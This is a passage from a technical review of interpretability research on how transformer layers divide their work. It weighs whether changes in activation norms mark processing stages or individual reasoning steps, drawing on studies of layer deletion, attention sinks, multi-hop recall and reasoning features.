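Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, studied 16 models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.2 and Phi families, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In the GPT-2 and Pythia models, they deleted each layer in turn, or swapped it with its neighbour, and compared the next-token predictions with the intact model's. The models generally kept 72 to 95 per cent of their top predictions. Deleting or swapping the first layer ruined the predictions in every model, and swapping the last two layers did so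 in some. In the middle layers, swapping did less harm than deleting.

Lad and colleagues propose four stages. In the first, "detokenisation", early layers combine the tokens of a word or name. Attention in these layers weights nearby tokens more heavily, and one head in layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B moves information from the earlier pieces of a split word to its last piece. The second stage, "feature engineering", occurs in the middle layers, where a probe that detects whether a word such as "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences works best. The logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix directly to an intermediate hidden state, still gives very uncertain predictions at this depth.

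"Prediction ensembling" begins around the midpoint, where prediction neurons, which raise the probability of particular tokens, start to appear. They are most common at about 85 per cent of the model's depth. In the last few layers, suppression neurons, which lower the probability of particular tokens, outnumber them. Lad and colleagues call this final stage "residual sharpening".

Lad and colleagues classify each neuron by the shape of its effects on the vocabulary scores. Doubling the neuron's weights would not change that shape, so the neuron counts are independent of the norm. But Lad and colleagues also list a growing MLP output norm as a sign of the final stage, so a late rise in the norm cannot independently confirm where that stage begins.

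The deletions and swaps are mainly evidence that the middle layers differ from those at the ends of the stack. If a new stage began sharply at the midpoint, swapping the two layers across it should do more harm than swapping two layers within a stage, because the later layer would run before the work it depends on. Lad and colleagues instead describe the middle layers in general as robust. The evidence for a border at the midpoint comes mostly from probes and neuron counts, which are correlational.

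One experiment does suggest a causal difference between the two halves. Repeating a block of five layers from the later half made the final predictions more confident than the intact model's. This fits the idea that late layers sharpen predictions, but it does not distinguish the third stage from the fourth. Lad and colleagues call the borders approximate and say that one layer may belong to several stages and that individual tokens may follow different paths.

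### Three phases in the geometry of predictions

In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni looked for borders between layers where the directions that hold information about the next token change. For every layer of eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models, they trained a linear correction to the hidden state, called a lens, that lets the model's output matrix predict the model's final output. They found the directions in which each correction is strongest and measured how similar those directions are in neighbouring layers. The measure ignores the overall size of the correction.

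On average, the similarity rises over the first 20 per cent of the depth, stays nearly flat for the next 59 per cent and falls over the last 21 per cent. The method searches for one breakpoint in each half of a smoothed curve, so it cannot find two borders between stages in the same half. Curves with a single peak fit the data well, but they can also rise and fall smoothly, without any such borders.

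The averages obscure a difference between shallow and deep models. In Qwen2.5, the last phase has about the same number of layers at every model depth, and almost all the additional layers in deeper models belong to the middle phase. If the last phase always had six layers, it would begin at 79 per cent of the depth in a 28-layer model and at 91 per cent in a 64-layer one. A border fixed at three-quarters of the depth, like the one in *The Tell-Tale Norm*, would then be too early in both.

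One norm measure, the norm of the updates, lines up with the last border. It grows throughout the model but accelerates sharply in the last phase, by up to a factor of ten. The norm of the hidden state need not follow the same pattern, because it also depends on the direction of the updates. Lombardo and colleagues found that updates are least perpendicular to the hidden state in this phase, but they report only the absolute value of the cosine, which doesn't show whether the updates point along the state or against it. If an update is half as long as the state, a cosine of 0.3 lengthens the state by 24 per cent, while a cosine of −0.3 shortens it by 3 per cent.

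The last phase also seems to have its own function. The logit lens ranks the model's final choice first about 1 per cent of the time in the first phase, 3 to 10 per cent in the second and 30 to 50 per cent in the third. In the second phase, the trained lens already does so about 56 per cent of the time. Much of the information about the final choice is therefore present before the large updates begin, and those updates convert it into a form the output matrix can use. On this evidence, a late surge in update size marks preparation for output more clearly than it marks reasoning, but the evidence is correlational because the researchers did not test the effect of changing the late updates.

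### A jump at the first token

The strongest evidence that a norm change marks a boundary between stages concerns the massive activations that a few tokens, usually the first, acquire in early layers. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo et al., 2025) connects these activations to attention sinks, where many heads direct most of their attention to a token that carries little meaning. It also connects them to compression valleys, where the hidden states of a text become less evenly spread over different directions, measured as a drop in entropy.

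Researchers ran about 7,500 school maths problems through six models from the Pythia, Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Bloom families. The norm of the first token typically jumped by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 within the first six layers. Where it jumped, entropy fell and attention sinks formed. From layer to layer, changes in this norm had an average correlation of −0.9 with changes in entropy and 0.58 with changes in the share of attention heads that act as sinks. Within each model, the jump came at the same layer for every input, and the pattern also appeared on code and ordinary prose.

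Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues then tested whether the jump causes the other two changes. In Llama-3-8B, they removed the output of the first layer's MLP for the first token only:

| Measure | Intact model | First token's MLP output removed |
|---|---|---|
| Norm of the first token compared with other tokens | At least 100 times as large | Less than twice as large |
| Entropy | 0.02 bits | 0.4–0.5 bits |
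| Share of heads acting as sinks | 85–100% | 0% |

In Qwen2 7B and Pythia 410M, the massive activation builds up at several layers. Removing it at one of these layers reduced the compression, and removing it at all of them eliminated the compression. In some cases, though, the sinks persisted after the compression was gone.

A vector written for a single token can therefore change how attention works for all the others. The sink token contributes almost nothing to the tokens that attend to it, so a head that attends mainly to the sink has almost no effect. Attention is spread over many tokens before the jump in norm, and becomes much less spread out afterwards. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues conclude that models mix information between tokens in the first 20 per cent of their layers, work on a compressed representation with little mixing until about 85 per cent of the way through, and then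 refine the prediction.

The norm itself may not be the cause. Each sublayer rescales its input, so the norm of the first token's activation vector does not reach later heads. Those heads still receive the vector's direction, which the massive entries mostly determine. Removing the MLP output changes both the norm and the direction, so the experiment cannot distinguish their effects.

The jump also gives little information about the norms of ordinary tokens. Plotting only those tokens is otherwise the safer way to study norms, but it would leave out the clearest marker of this border. Applied token by token, Shemiranifar's rule would mark the jump as activity for the first token and could still classify the same layer as a void for every other token.

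The compression valley can appear without ordinary tokens becoming more alike. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that if the first token's squared norm is M and the other tokens' squared norms add up to R, one direction must account for at least M/(M + R) of the total squared norm. If the first token has norm 2,622 and 99 other tokens each have norm 19, that bound is 99.5 per cent, even if the 99 ordinary vectors are as varied as before.

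In *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) discarded the first few tokens and others with unusually high norms. In eight trained models, the effective number of directions over which a document's remaining tokens vary rose slightly, then declined gradually. This suggests that the first token produces most of the sudden compression.

The border at 85 per cent of the depth is less convincing than the first. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues place it where the norms of ordinary tokens catch up with the first token's, but they report that ordinary norms start to rise at 40 to 60 per cent. Smooth growth could also produce an apparent border late in the model. Suppose the first token has a constant norm of 1,000, while 99 ordinary tokens start at 1 and grow by 16 per cent at each of 32 layers. The first token's share of the total squared length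 is still 99 per cent after layer 16 and 89 per cent after layer 24, but only 43 per cent at the end. Most of the "decompression" happens in the last quarter, even though ordinary norms grow at the same rate at every layer.

In Gemma 7B, the first token has a high norm from the start, and the early layers create a similar disparity by reducing the other tokens' norms. A jump in the first token's norm is therefore not a universal marker. The pattern also appears outside language models. *Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models* (2026) reports a surge in the largest token norms together with compression at layer 11 of Evo, a model trained on DNA.

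### Idle by the norm, active in reasoning

The idle-layer claim conflicts with other evidence most directly in the middle layers. In Qwen2.5-7B, Shemiranifar's rule marks layers 4 to 17, roughly 14 to 61 per cent of the way through the model, as active for less than a fifth of tokens. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, place abstract reasoning in the interior layers. They studied three Qwen3 models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma3-12B.

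One of their tests used word sequences with the same pattern but different words, such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil". They trained a probe to identify the pattern from each layer's update using one set of words, then tested it on the other set. The probe transferred best in the middle layers, where the identity of the visible word was harder to recover. These updates therefore contain information about the relation between words that does not depend on which words they are. But recognising a repeated pattern is a simple form of abstraction, much simpler than solving a problem in several steps.

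Zhang, Shen and colleagues also scored attention heads by how they interact while the model solves maths problems. They recorded the norm of each head's output at every generated token and measured how well the current norms of two heads predict their norms at the next token. A head counts as "composition-oriented" when more of this predictive information comes only from both heads together than from either one alone. These heads were concentrated in the middle layers of Qwen3-8B. They standardised each head's norms before scoring, so a head could not score highly just because its output was large.

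To test whether these heads matter, the researchers removed them step by step and measured accuracy on GSM8K. Accuracy fell fastest when they removed the most composition-oriented heads first, more slowly when they removed heads at random, and slowest when they removed the least composition-oriented heads first. In a separate test, they removed whole layers and measured how much the updates of later layers changed. Removing middle layers tended to cause the largest changes.

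This evidence suggests that the interior layers are important for reasoning, but it doesn't show that reasoning happens only there. The head experiment excluded the first and last layers, and Lad and colleagues found that disturbing the first layer did the most damage. The random comparison also did not match heads by depth, so some of the difference in accuracy could come from the heads' depth rather than their composition scores. A large change in later updates does not necessarily mean that the answer changes.

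Even so, the conflict with the void label has a simple geometric explanation. Zhang, Shen and colleagues found that updates in the outer layers of Qwen3-8B tend to reinforce directions already in the residual stream, while those in the middle are closer to perpendicular or point partly against them. Signed norm change rewards reinforcement. The table shows three updates, each 20 per cent as long as the hidden state:

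| Cosine between update and state | Signed norm change | Turn |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +11.4% | 8.9° |
| 0 | +2.0% | 11.3° |
| −0.1 | 0% | 11.5° |

The update that increases a hidden state's norm the most changes its direction the least. A layer that reorganises the state can therefore appear inactive when measured by norm change, because of the same property that Zhang, Shen and colleagues associate with transforming information.

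This explanation does not cover every model. Llama-3.1-8B has a pronounced region of negative cosines in its middle layers, but Shemiranifar's map of the closely related Llama-3-8B has no long run of voids. An update that points slightly backwards can still lengthen the state if it is large enough. For example, an update half as long as the state, with a cosine of −0.2, lengthens it by 2.5 per cent.

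The results of skipping layers also conflict less with a role in reasoning than they seem to. Shemiranifar tested multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, while Zhang, Shen and colleagues tested written solutions. If a model keeps 95 per cent of its top predictions after losing a layer, a solution of 200 tokens would contain about ten changed tokens. Most might only change the wording, but a single wrong number can make the answer wrong.

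A direct test would be to label the layers of Qwen3-8B with Shemiranifar's rule and run the word-pattern probe on the updates from the layers labeled as voids. The test would also compare GSM8K accuracy after skipping the voids with accuracy after skipping the same number of active layers at similar depths. If the voids' updates contained the pattern information and skipping the voids lowered accuracy as much as skipping the active layers, the claim that voids are idle would be wrong for that model.

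### The borders side by side

The proposed borders agree better near the ends of the stack than in the middle. The table gives them as percentages of depth.

| Study | Evidence | Early border | Middle border | Late border |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lad and colleagues | Probes, neuron types, interventions | Within the early layers | About 50% | About 90% |
| Lombardo and colleagues | Directions that predict the next token | 20% | None | 79% |
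| Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues | First token's norm, attention, entropy | 20% at the latest | None | 85% |
| Zhang, Shen and colleagues | Head interactions, pattern probes, interventions | Varies by model | None | Varies by model |
| Song and colleagues | Spread of hidden states | 11% | None | None |
| *The Tell-Tale Norm* | Reasoning features | None | None | 75% |

Some of the agreement comes from rounding and averaging. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues put the early border at 20 per cent of the model's depth, but the first token's norm jumps at 3 per cent in Llama-3-8B (the first of 32 layers) and at 21 per cent in Pythia 410M (layer 5 of 24). The late borders, at 79 and 85 per cent, are six points apart, and a border placed at random in the second half of a model would fall within six points of 85 per cent about a quarter of the time.

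Comparing norms and other evidence within the same model families gives a mixed result:

| Family | What the norm does | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | In GPT2-XL, grows at a steady rate from 10 to 85% | Prediction neurons appear from about 50% |
| Pythia | In the 410M model, jumps for the first token at 21% | Attention becomes less spread out at the jump; prediction neurons appear from about 50% |
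| Llama 3 | In the 8B model, jumps for the first token at 3%; changes little for the average token from about 16 to 47% | In Llama-3.1-8B, pattern information is strongest in the interior |
| Qwen2.5 | In the 7B model, changes little from about 18 to 54%; across the family, updates grow sharply in roughly the last fifth | Prediction directions change at about 20 and 79% |
| Qwen3 | Rises mainly after 75% | Pattern information is strongest in the interior |

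Near the output, the norm and the other measures often change together. The norm's steady growth in GPT2-XL ends at about the depth where prediction neurons are most common, and the large updates in Qwen2.5 coincide with the last geometric phase. These matches are evidence that the final layers do something different, but they do not show what.

The match is weaker in the middle layers. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the norms of ordinary tokens start to rise 40 to 60 per cent of the way through the model. In their larger models, accuracy on multiple-choice questions, measured at intermediate layers with the logit lens, also stays mostly flat until about that depth and then rises. Lad and colleagues place the start of prediction at the midpoint, and Csordás and colleagues report a drop in relative update size there. A change in the norm might therefore accompany the shift towards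 prediction in some models.

GPT2-XL is a counterexample, because its norm grows by about the same percentage per layer before and after the midpoint, where prediction neurons begin to appear. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues decline to treat the mid-depth rise in accuracy as a separate phase, because massive activations do not mark it off. Since their phases are partly defined by the norm, they cannot show that every functional change comes with a norm change, and this rise in accuracy appears to be one that does not.

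In Qwen3, *The Tell-Tale Norm* uses activation norms to place the most intense reasoning in the last quarter of the layers, while Zhang, Shen and colleagues find the strongest pattern information and the greatest downstream influence in the interior layers. Both could be right if "reasoning" means different things. A model could work out a relation in its middle layers and then activate features for words like "therefore" as it prepares to write the next token. The late rise in the norm would then not show where the model made the inference.

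### Sharp borders or gradual change

Song and colleagues describe the path through the layers as a nearly continuous flow. Their "phases" distinguish trained from untrained networks, not successive stages within a model. The researchers reduce each layer's hidden states for a document to two numbers. The first measures how far the document's average state lies from that of other documents, relative to the spread within the document. The second is the effective number of directions in that spread, which is 2 if the variation is divided equally between two directions. Doubling every hidden state changes neither number, so growth in the norm alone cannot create a boundary in their results.

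The eight trained models have 28 to 48 layers and come from five families. Their hidden states enter a small region of this two-number map at a median depth of 11 per cent and stay there. The hidden states of randomly initialised networks mostly drift towards one of two extremes, and in 156 runs the direction depended largely on the scale of the random weights.

To describe the movement, Song and colleagues use the equation

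v_{t+1} = αv_t + F(x_t) + η_t

where x_t is the position on the map after layer t, v_t is the step that led there, F is the average push at that position, and η_t is whatever remains. The number α measures how much one step carries over into the next, and in trained models it is about zero. The push depends on the position and not on the layer number, so the same rule describes layer 10 and layer 30 if they start from the same point.

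That fits gradual change but does not test whether there are stages. Song and colleagues assume that layers acting on the same state have similar effects, and any differences between such layers go into the remainder, η. In trained models, η is typically about twice as large as the average push, so the equation could be treating the effect of a layer with a special function as noise. The map also leaves out the embedding and the final layer, and two numbers are not enough to tell whether a layer retrieves a fact or suppresses a word.

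Lombardo and colleagues' borders are not abrupt in every respect either, because the trained lens's accuracy rises steadily across both of them.

Apart from the first token's jump, the best evidence for sharp borders comes from Lad and colleagues, who compared hidden states across all pairs of layers. Using centred kernel alignment, a similarity score that ignores overall scale, they found block-like groups of similar layers in several models. With gradual change, similarity would more naturally fade with the distance between layers. But the blocks show only that neighbouring layers hold similar representations, not that they share a function. In their deletion experiments, Lad and colleagues also mostly measured how much the predictions changed, not what kind of error the model made.

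## Whether separate reasoning steps occupy separate layers

A norm change might mark the layer at which a model makes one particular inference, which is narrower than a general processing stage. This is possible only if inferences happen at identifiable layers. Several groups have looked for such layers by asking models questions that require two or more facts and an immediate answer.

### One question, two facts

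A model might complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" by finding the state in earlier layers and the capital in later ones. For example, "Texas" might become readable from the hidden state of the token "Dallas" at layer 9. Attention might carry it to the last token, "is", at layer 12, and "Austin" might become readable there at layer 16. Replacing Texas with California in the hidden state of "Dallas" at layer 10 would then change the answer to "Sacramento". The same replacement at layer 14 would not change the answer, because attention would already have carried Texas to "is".

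The model might also answer from a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, without using Texas. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tested this prompt on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They traced how features influenced one another in an approximate copy of the model, then intervened in the model itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features for naming a capital. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

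The answer therefore depends on Texas, although a shortcut operates alongside the two-step path. Lindsey and colleagues' method worked well on this example, but they say it gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Information only moves forward through the layers, so a step that uses an earlier result must come at least one sublayer later. The Dallas experiment therefore establishes the order of the two steps, but not that they are far apart or that they happen at the same layers for other questions.

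### Where the two facts become readable

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for the layers where each reasoning step happens, using 82,020 questions such as "the spouse of the performer of Imagine is". They excluded questions that a model could still answer when the song or the word "performer" was left out. They read hidden states with a method called Patchscopes, which inserts a hidden state into another prompt that gets the model to write a description. They then checked whether the model described John Lennon (the intermediate answer) or Yoko Ono (the final answer).

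The table covers questions that each model answered correctly. The layer numbers are averages, and the percentages show how often the method found the fact at all.

| Model | Layers | Intermediate fact readable at the end of "Imagine" | Information reaches the last token | Answer readable at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 (56%) | 12.8 | 16.2 (73%) |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 (49%) | 15.5 | 16.9 (71%) |
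| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 (46%) | 10.2 | 13.5 (74%) |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 (63%) | 29.1 | 30.7 (86%) |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 (75%) | 11.9 | 14.1 (80%) |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 (73%) | 11.2 | 13.5 (77%) |

The two facts come in the expected order in all six models, but the gap between them ranges from 27 per cent of the depth in Pythia 6.9B to less than 5 per cent in LLaMA 3 70B. The averages for the two facts also come from different sets of questions, because the method often found one fact but not the other. The test for a readable fact is also generous, because Biran and colleagues tried each hidden state at every layer of the second prompt, sampled three continuations each time, and counted a single hit as success.

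Two further experiments tested whether the models use this information. One stopped the last token from attending to the end of "Imagine" over seven layers at a time and checked whether the answer changed. The other used questions that a model got wrong even though it could recall both facts separately. It copied a hidden state from a later layer back into an earlier one and let the model continue. For 32 to 66 per cent of these questions, depending on the model and token, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer.

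Biran and colleagues conclude that the model computed the intermediate fact too late, so the remaining layers could not retrieve the second fact. This explanation fits the result, but a 32-layer model has 496 pairs of a later and an earlier layer, and a question counted as a success if any one pair produced the correct answer. Some of the gain could therefore come from making many attempts at questions the model nearly got right.

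*Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (2024) adds causal evidence about the second step. Disturbing information about the intermediate fact at the last token in layers 17 to 21 affected the answer, while a control intervention had a negligible effect at every layer. Earlier work found that models recall single facts mostly through shallow MLPs at the subject's token. The depth of a factual lookup may therefore depend on its place in the reasoning chain.

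### Longer chains

With more than two facts, the layers no longer follow the order of the reasoning steps. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied Patchscopes to questions with two to four steps that GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B answered correctly. In Llama 3 8B, the first intermediate fact became readable at the subject token around layers 4 to 6, regardless of the number of steps. The final answer became readable at the last token at layer 10.1 on average for two steps, 4.6 for three and 4.2 for four. In four-step questions, the first intermediate fact became readable at layer 5.6, after the answer that logically depends on it.

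A model that worked through the reasoning chain one group of layers at a time could not produce this pattern. The paper proposes that early layers recall many candidates at once, guided by the question's wording, and that attention in deeper layers selects the answer. For example, if a question ends by asking for a capital, capital cities become likely answers before the model has identified the country.

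The early answer may have little effect on the prediction. In Llama 3 8B, disturbing the last token's early states changed the prediction much less than disturbing the subject's. In GPT-J, a weaker model, the last tokens' early states mattered more. An answer readable at layer 4 may therefore be provisional, with other computation confirming it later, so the first layer where an answer is readable is a poor definition of where a reasoning step happens.

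Models trained specifically on chains of facts behave more regularly. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) reports that such models look up the intermediate facts layer by layer. Its evidence includes an activation-patching test on 3,000 held-out questions, which separately measures the effect of corrupting each fact in a chain.

### Two tasks in one prompt

In *Internal Chain-of-Thought*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied steps that are operations rather than facts. They used 15 tasks that combine two operations, such as finding the opposite of a word and capitalising it ("fast" becomes "Slow"). The model has to infer both operations from five examples in the prompt. They blocked attention to the examples from a chosen layer onwards in four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. When the block began at an early layer, the models tended to give a half-finished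 answer, such as "slow". As the starting layer moved deeper, the full answer, "Slow", replaced it.

This suggests that information about the two rules reaches the last token at different depths. In runs without blocking, the logit lens shows a similar pattern, with the intermediate answer strongest in the middle layers and the final answer overtaking it in later layers.

Yang and colleagues also extracted the average hidden state for a combined task and inserted it into example-free prompts for one of the operations. In Llama-3.1-8B, this recovered on average 66 per cent of the benefit of giving examples. For the task that turns "fast" into "Slow", it recovered 92 per cent for finding the opposite but only 24 per cent for capitalising. Because they used the best layer for each operation, these percentages show that the state contains both rules but not that the rules sit at different depths.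 They also note that the clear handover depends partly on their choice of two very different operations, and that similar ones might be harder to separate.

### The drop at the middle of Llama

If models reason step by step through their layers, later layers should build on the results of earlier ones. Csordás and colleagues examined this mainly in Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, using ten problems from GSM8K. The relative update size is fairly constant through the first half of the model, drops sharply near the middle, especially in the attention sublayers, and rises again in the last few layers. The smaller and larger Llama 3.1 models show much the same pattern.

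The cosine between a layer's update and the hidden state changes from negative to positive at the same depth. Most layers in the first half partly erase what is in the residual stream, and those in the second half reinforce it.

To find out whether layers depend on one another, the researchers skipped one layer at a time and measured how much each later layer's update changed relative to its original length. For example, if an update of (3, 4) becomes (3, 1), the change has length 3 and the original has length 5, so the relative change is 0.6. Skipping a layer in the first half changed later updates a lot, while skipping one in the second half changed them much less. Yet the second-half layers mattered just as much for the prediction. They seem to contribute separately to the next-token prediction, without using each other's results much.

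The contrast was starker when the researchers skipped the layer only up to some point in the text and measured the effect on later tokens. Skipping layers in the second half had almost no effect on those tokens, except for a few layers at the very top. The logit lens's predictions also begin to match the model's final prediction near the midpoint. Csordás and colleagues infer that the first half computes results that later tokens can reuse and that the second half refines the current prediction.

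This is the best match so far between a norm-based measure and a change in function, because the skipping tests independently support it. But it marks the end of a long phase in which layers build on each other, rather than a reasoning step. The pattern also varies between model families. Relative update size stays steadier in Qwen 3, and in Qwen 3 32B the early layers contribute less than the late ones and seem to work independently until about layer 40.

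### Do harder problems use more layers?

If each reasoning step needs its own layers, problems with more steps should use deeper layers. Csordás and colleagues gave each problem a depth score, which is the average layer number weighted by each layer's influence on later tokens. For example, three layers with influences of 3, 2 and 1 score 1.67, while influences of 1, 2 and 3 score 2.33. In samples of 20 problems per level, the score did not rise with the difficulty of maths problems or with the number of facts in a question.

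They also replaced a prompt token's hidden state with an uninformative average, one layer at a time, to find the layers at which the output still depends on it. In an arithmetic problem, every token mattered until about the middle of the model. Numbers used later in the calculation didn't stay important into deeper layers than numbers used earlier, though they would have if the model did the steps in order. The results for a question that required two facts were less clear.

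These results conflict less with *Hopping Too Late* than they seem to. In that study, the answer is readable on average before the halfway point in five of the six models and just after it in the sixth. A model could take two steps within its first half and still stop needing the prompt tokens by the middle. The depth score counts influence on later tokens, so it would also miss a second step that affects only the token the model is about to write.

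Csordás and colleagues also trained a linear map from every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to every layer of Qwen 2.5 14B. The best matches were at equal relative depths, so layer 14 of 28 corresponds roughly to layer 24 of 48. They conclude that the deeper model spreads the same computation over more layers rather than adding new steps at the end. However, the test covers only one pair of models, and its error measure mainly reflects the components that make up most of the hidden state's length. It could therefore barely register an additional inference that the map can't predict. If the map's error is already 50 per cent of the state's length, a component for that inference that is a tenth as long as the state and perpendicular to the rest of the error raises the total only to 51 per cent.

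*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* supports the fixed-depth view. In the 64-layer Qwen2.5-32B, the cosine changes sign at layer 43 on everyday common-sense questions and at layer 46 on both school maths and competition maths. In a version trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, it changes sign at layers 42, 42 and 46 on the same three tests. Training a model to reason at length apparently doesn't increase its effective depth per token. One of the paper's less stable measures, based on the logit lens, puts the effective depth of a small reasoning model at layers 20 and 24 on two of the tests and at layer 1 on the other.

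### Replies to the fixed-depth view

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) argues that easier subtasks finish in shallower layers. On multiple-choice questions, early layers rank the valid option letters highest, and deeper layers choose between them. These subtasks happen roughly in sequence, but recognising that the answer must be A, B, C or D is more a matter of format than a first step of reasoning.

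Curth and colleagues suspected that earlier studies had missed differences between easy and hard problems because they averaged over many answer tokens and defined difficulty loosely. They tested models on family stories that require combining 2 to 10 relationships and always have a single-token answer, such as "grandson". In some larger models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the logit lens began to show the right answer several layers earlier for short chains of relationships than for long ones. Most smaller models showed little difference, but they were also poor at the task.

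They then changed one relationship in a story and restored the original hidden state at one token and layer to see whether the original answer came back. In longer stories, information about the relationship left its own token at an earlier layer. It also reached the final token at an earlier layer in stories about siblings only, but not in stories with more varied relationships. The models thus seem to start combining information at earlier layers when there is more to combine, which differs from adding steps at the end.

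Curth and colleagues trained all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models on such stories and found clearer layering, with the right answer appearing in later layers for longer chains. Those models lost their general language ability and did worse on chains longer than the ones in training. A method that changed only the attention sublayers largely preserved language ability in most models and worked on longer chains, but the answer appeared at about the same depth for every length. Models may therefore learn step-by-step layering under narrow training and mostly not use it otherwise.

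Whether layers build on each other at all is a broader question. Liu and colleagues, in their study of Pythia's similar middle layers, contrast "compositional assembly", in which each layer works on the results of earlier ones, with "ensemble averaging", in which many layers make similar estimates and the average reduces the error. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, measured the dependence directly. If g(h) is the update that a layer makes for input h, and u is the update from the layer before it, their measure for the pair is

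g(h + u) − g(h)

This is zero if the later layer would have written the same thing anyway. For larger groups, they subtract everything that smaller groups can explain. In Pythia-6.9B, the length of this joint component relative to the last layer's update rose during training from 0.30 to 0.54 for pairs of neighbouring layers, and from 0.02 to 1.40 for groups of six. (It can exceed 1, so it isn't a share of the update.)

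Kim and Lim then compared deleting the joint component from the residual stream with subtracting a random vector of the same length at the same place. Deleting the component raised perplexity more in all 35 combinations of model and group size, and by a factor of more than 100 in the largest models. Two disturbances with equal norms can therefore have very different effects. A random vector is a weak baseline because most directions have little effect on later layers, but the result is still hard to reconcile with layers that work independently. However, the test used ordinary Wikipedia text and doesn't connect any group of layers with a reasoning step.

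### Reflection in three groups of layers

Reasoning models often write "Wait" before checking their work. Du, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *From Latent Signals to Reflection Behavior*, traced what happens across the layers just before a model writes it. They used 200 GSM8K problems, which gave 535 occurrences in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and 1,553 in Qwen3-4B-Thinking.

| What the researchers found | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (28 layers) | Qwen3-4B-Thinking (36 layers) |
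|---|---|---|
| A direction that separates requests for detailed and concise reasoning | 8–15 | 11–22 |
| Words such as "but" and "so" become likely | 16–21 | 23–27 |
| "Wait" and similar words become likely | 22–27 | 28–35 |

Two interventions tested the sequence. One added "Be detailed" or "Be concise" to the prompt, and the other pushed the hidden state along the direction in the first group of layers. In both cases, as predicted, a push towards detail made "but" more likely relative to "so" in the middle group and raised the probability of "Wait" in the last. A push towards brevity did the opposite. The results also held for "Hmm" and for medical questions.

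The experiments are good evidence that the early group influences the later ones. They are weaker evidence for a chain, because Du and colleagues didn't intervene on the middle group by itself. Intervening on the early group might change "but" and "Wait" separately. The two sets of words also overlap, since both include "Wait" and "But".

The study doesn't measure norms, but its layers can be compared with those in studies that do. Du and colleagues could control the length of the reasoning most reliably in layers 8 to 15 of the DeepSeek model. These layers lie within the long run of voids that Shemiranifar found in Qwen2.5-7B, which has the same architecture but different training. In Qwen3-4B, the last group of layers, where the decision to reflect is already being turned into a word, nearly matches the late norm rise that *The Tell-Tale Norm* reports for Qwen3 models.

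### The measurement nobody has made

None of these studies reports a norm change at the layer where a particular inference occurs. Curth and colleagues came closest, in an appendix that compares relative update size between short and long family stories. Averaged over all tokens, updates were slightly larger for longer stories in some middle and later layers, but not at the final token, where the model should do most of its work on the question. Longer stories also contain different tokens, which could shift the average without any extra reasoning. And because the comparison is between whole problems, it couldn't show a norm change at the layer where a single step occurs.

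A rough comparison between studies gives no sign that the reasoning steps line up with the sharp drop in relative update size. In LLaMA 3 70B, the intermediate fact becomes readable around layer 27 and the answer around layer 31. In the closely related Llama 3.1 70B, the drop comes near layer 40. Biran and colleagues also found that MLP updates first favour the predicted word at about layer 68. The location of the second step therefore depends on the method, but neither estimate matches the drop.

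A proper test would first locate the step without using norms. For the Dallas question, researchers could replace one layer's update at the "Dallas" token with the update from the Oakland prompt, and find the layers where this changes the answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento". They would then compare the signed norm change, relative update size and angle at those layers with the same measurements on prompts that don't need the step, such as one that only describes Dallas. With several hundred questions, they could align the curves at the layer where each question's step occurs. If extra norm change reflects the step, it should appear at layer 9 for a question whose step is there and at layer 12 for a question whose step is there. A bump at layer 9 for every question would be a property of that layer and not evidence of the inference.

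A reasoning step could have a very small effect on the norm. Suppose a layer normally adds an update 20 per cent as long as the hidden state and at right angles to it, and writing "Texas" adds another component, 5 per cent as long as the hidden state and at right angles to both. The signed norm change would rise from 1.98 to 2.10 per cent. If the layer wrote "California" at the same length instead, every norm would be the same but the answer would be wrong.

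## Whether larger norms indicate reasoning

Zhang and colleagues tested whether high-norm states matter by weakening and reprocessing them. Their argument that such states matter for reasoning in particular relies on features found with sparse autoencoders, correlations between those features and the norm, and a theorem meant to explain the correlations.

### Finding features for reasoning

A sparse autoencoder approximates a hidden state as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each direction belongs to one feature, and its weight is that feature's activation. The encoder computes the activations, which are never negative and mostly zero, and the decoder adds up the weighted directions. Training rewards a close match to the original state and penalises the sum of the activations, so the network learns to use few features at a time. For example, it might rebuild a state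 as 3 times a "polynomial" direction plus 4 times a "therefore" direction.

Zhang and colleagues trained one sparse autoencoder per layer on hidden states from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They had each model answer the same questions twice, once with written reasoning ("thinking") and once directly ("non-thinking"). Each feature's score is its average activation over tokens in the thinking answers minus its average over tokens in the non-thinking answers. They treated the highest-scoring features in each layer as reasoning features.

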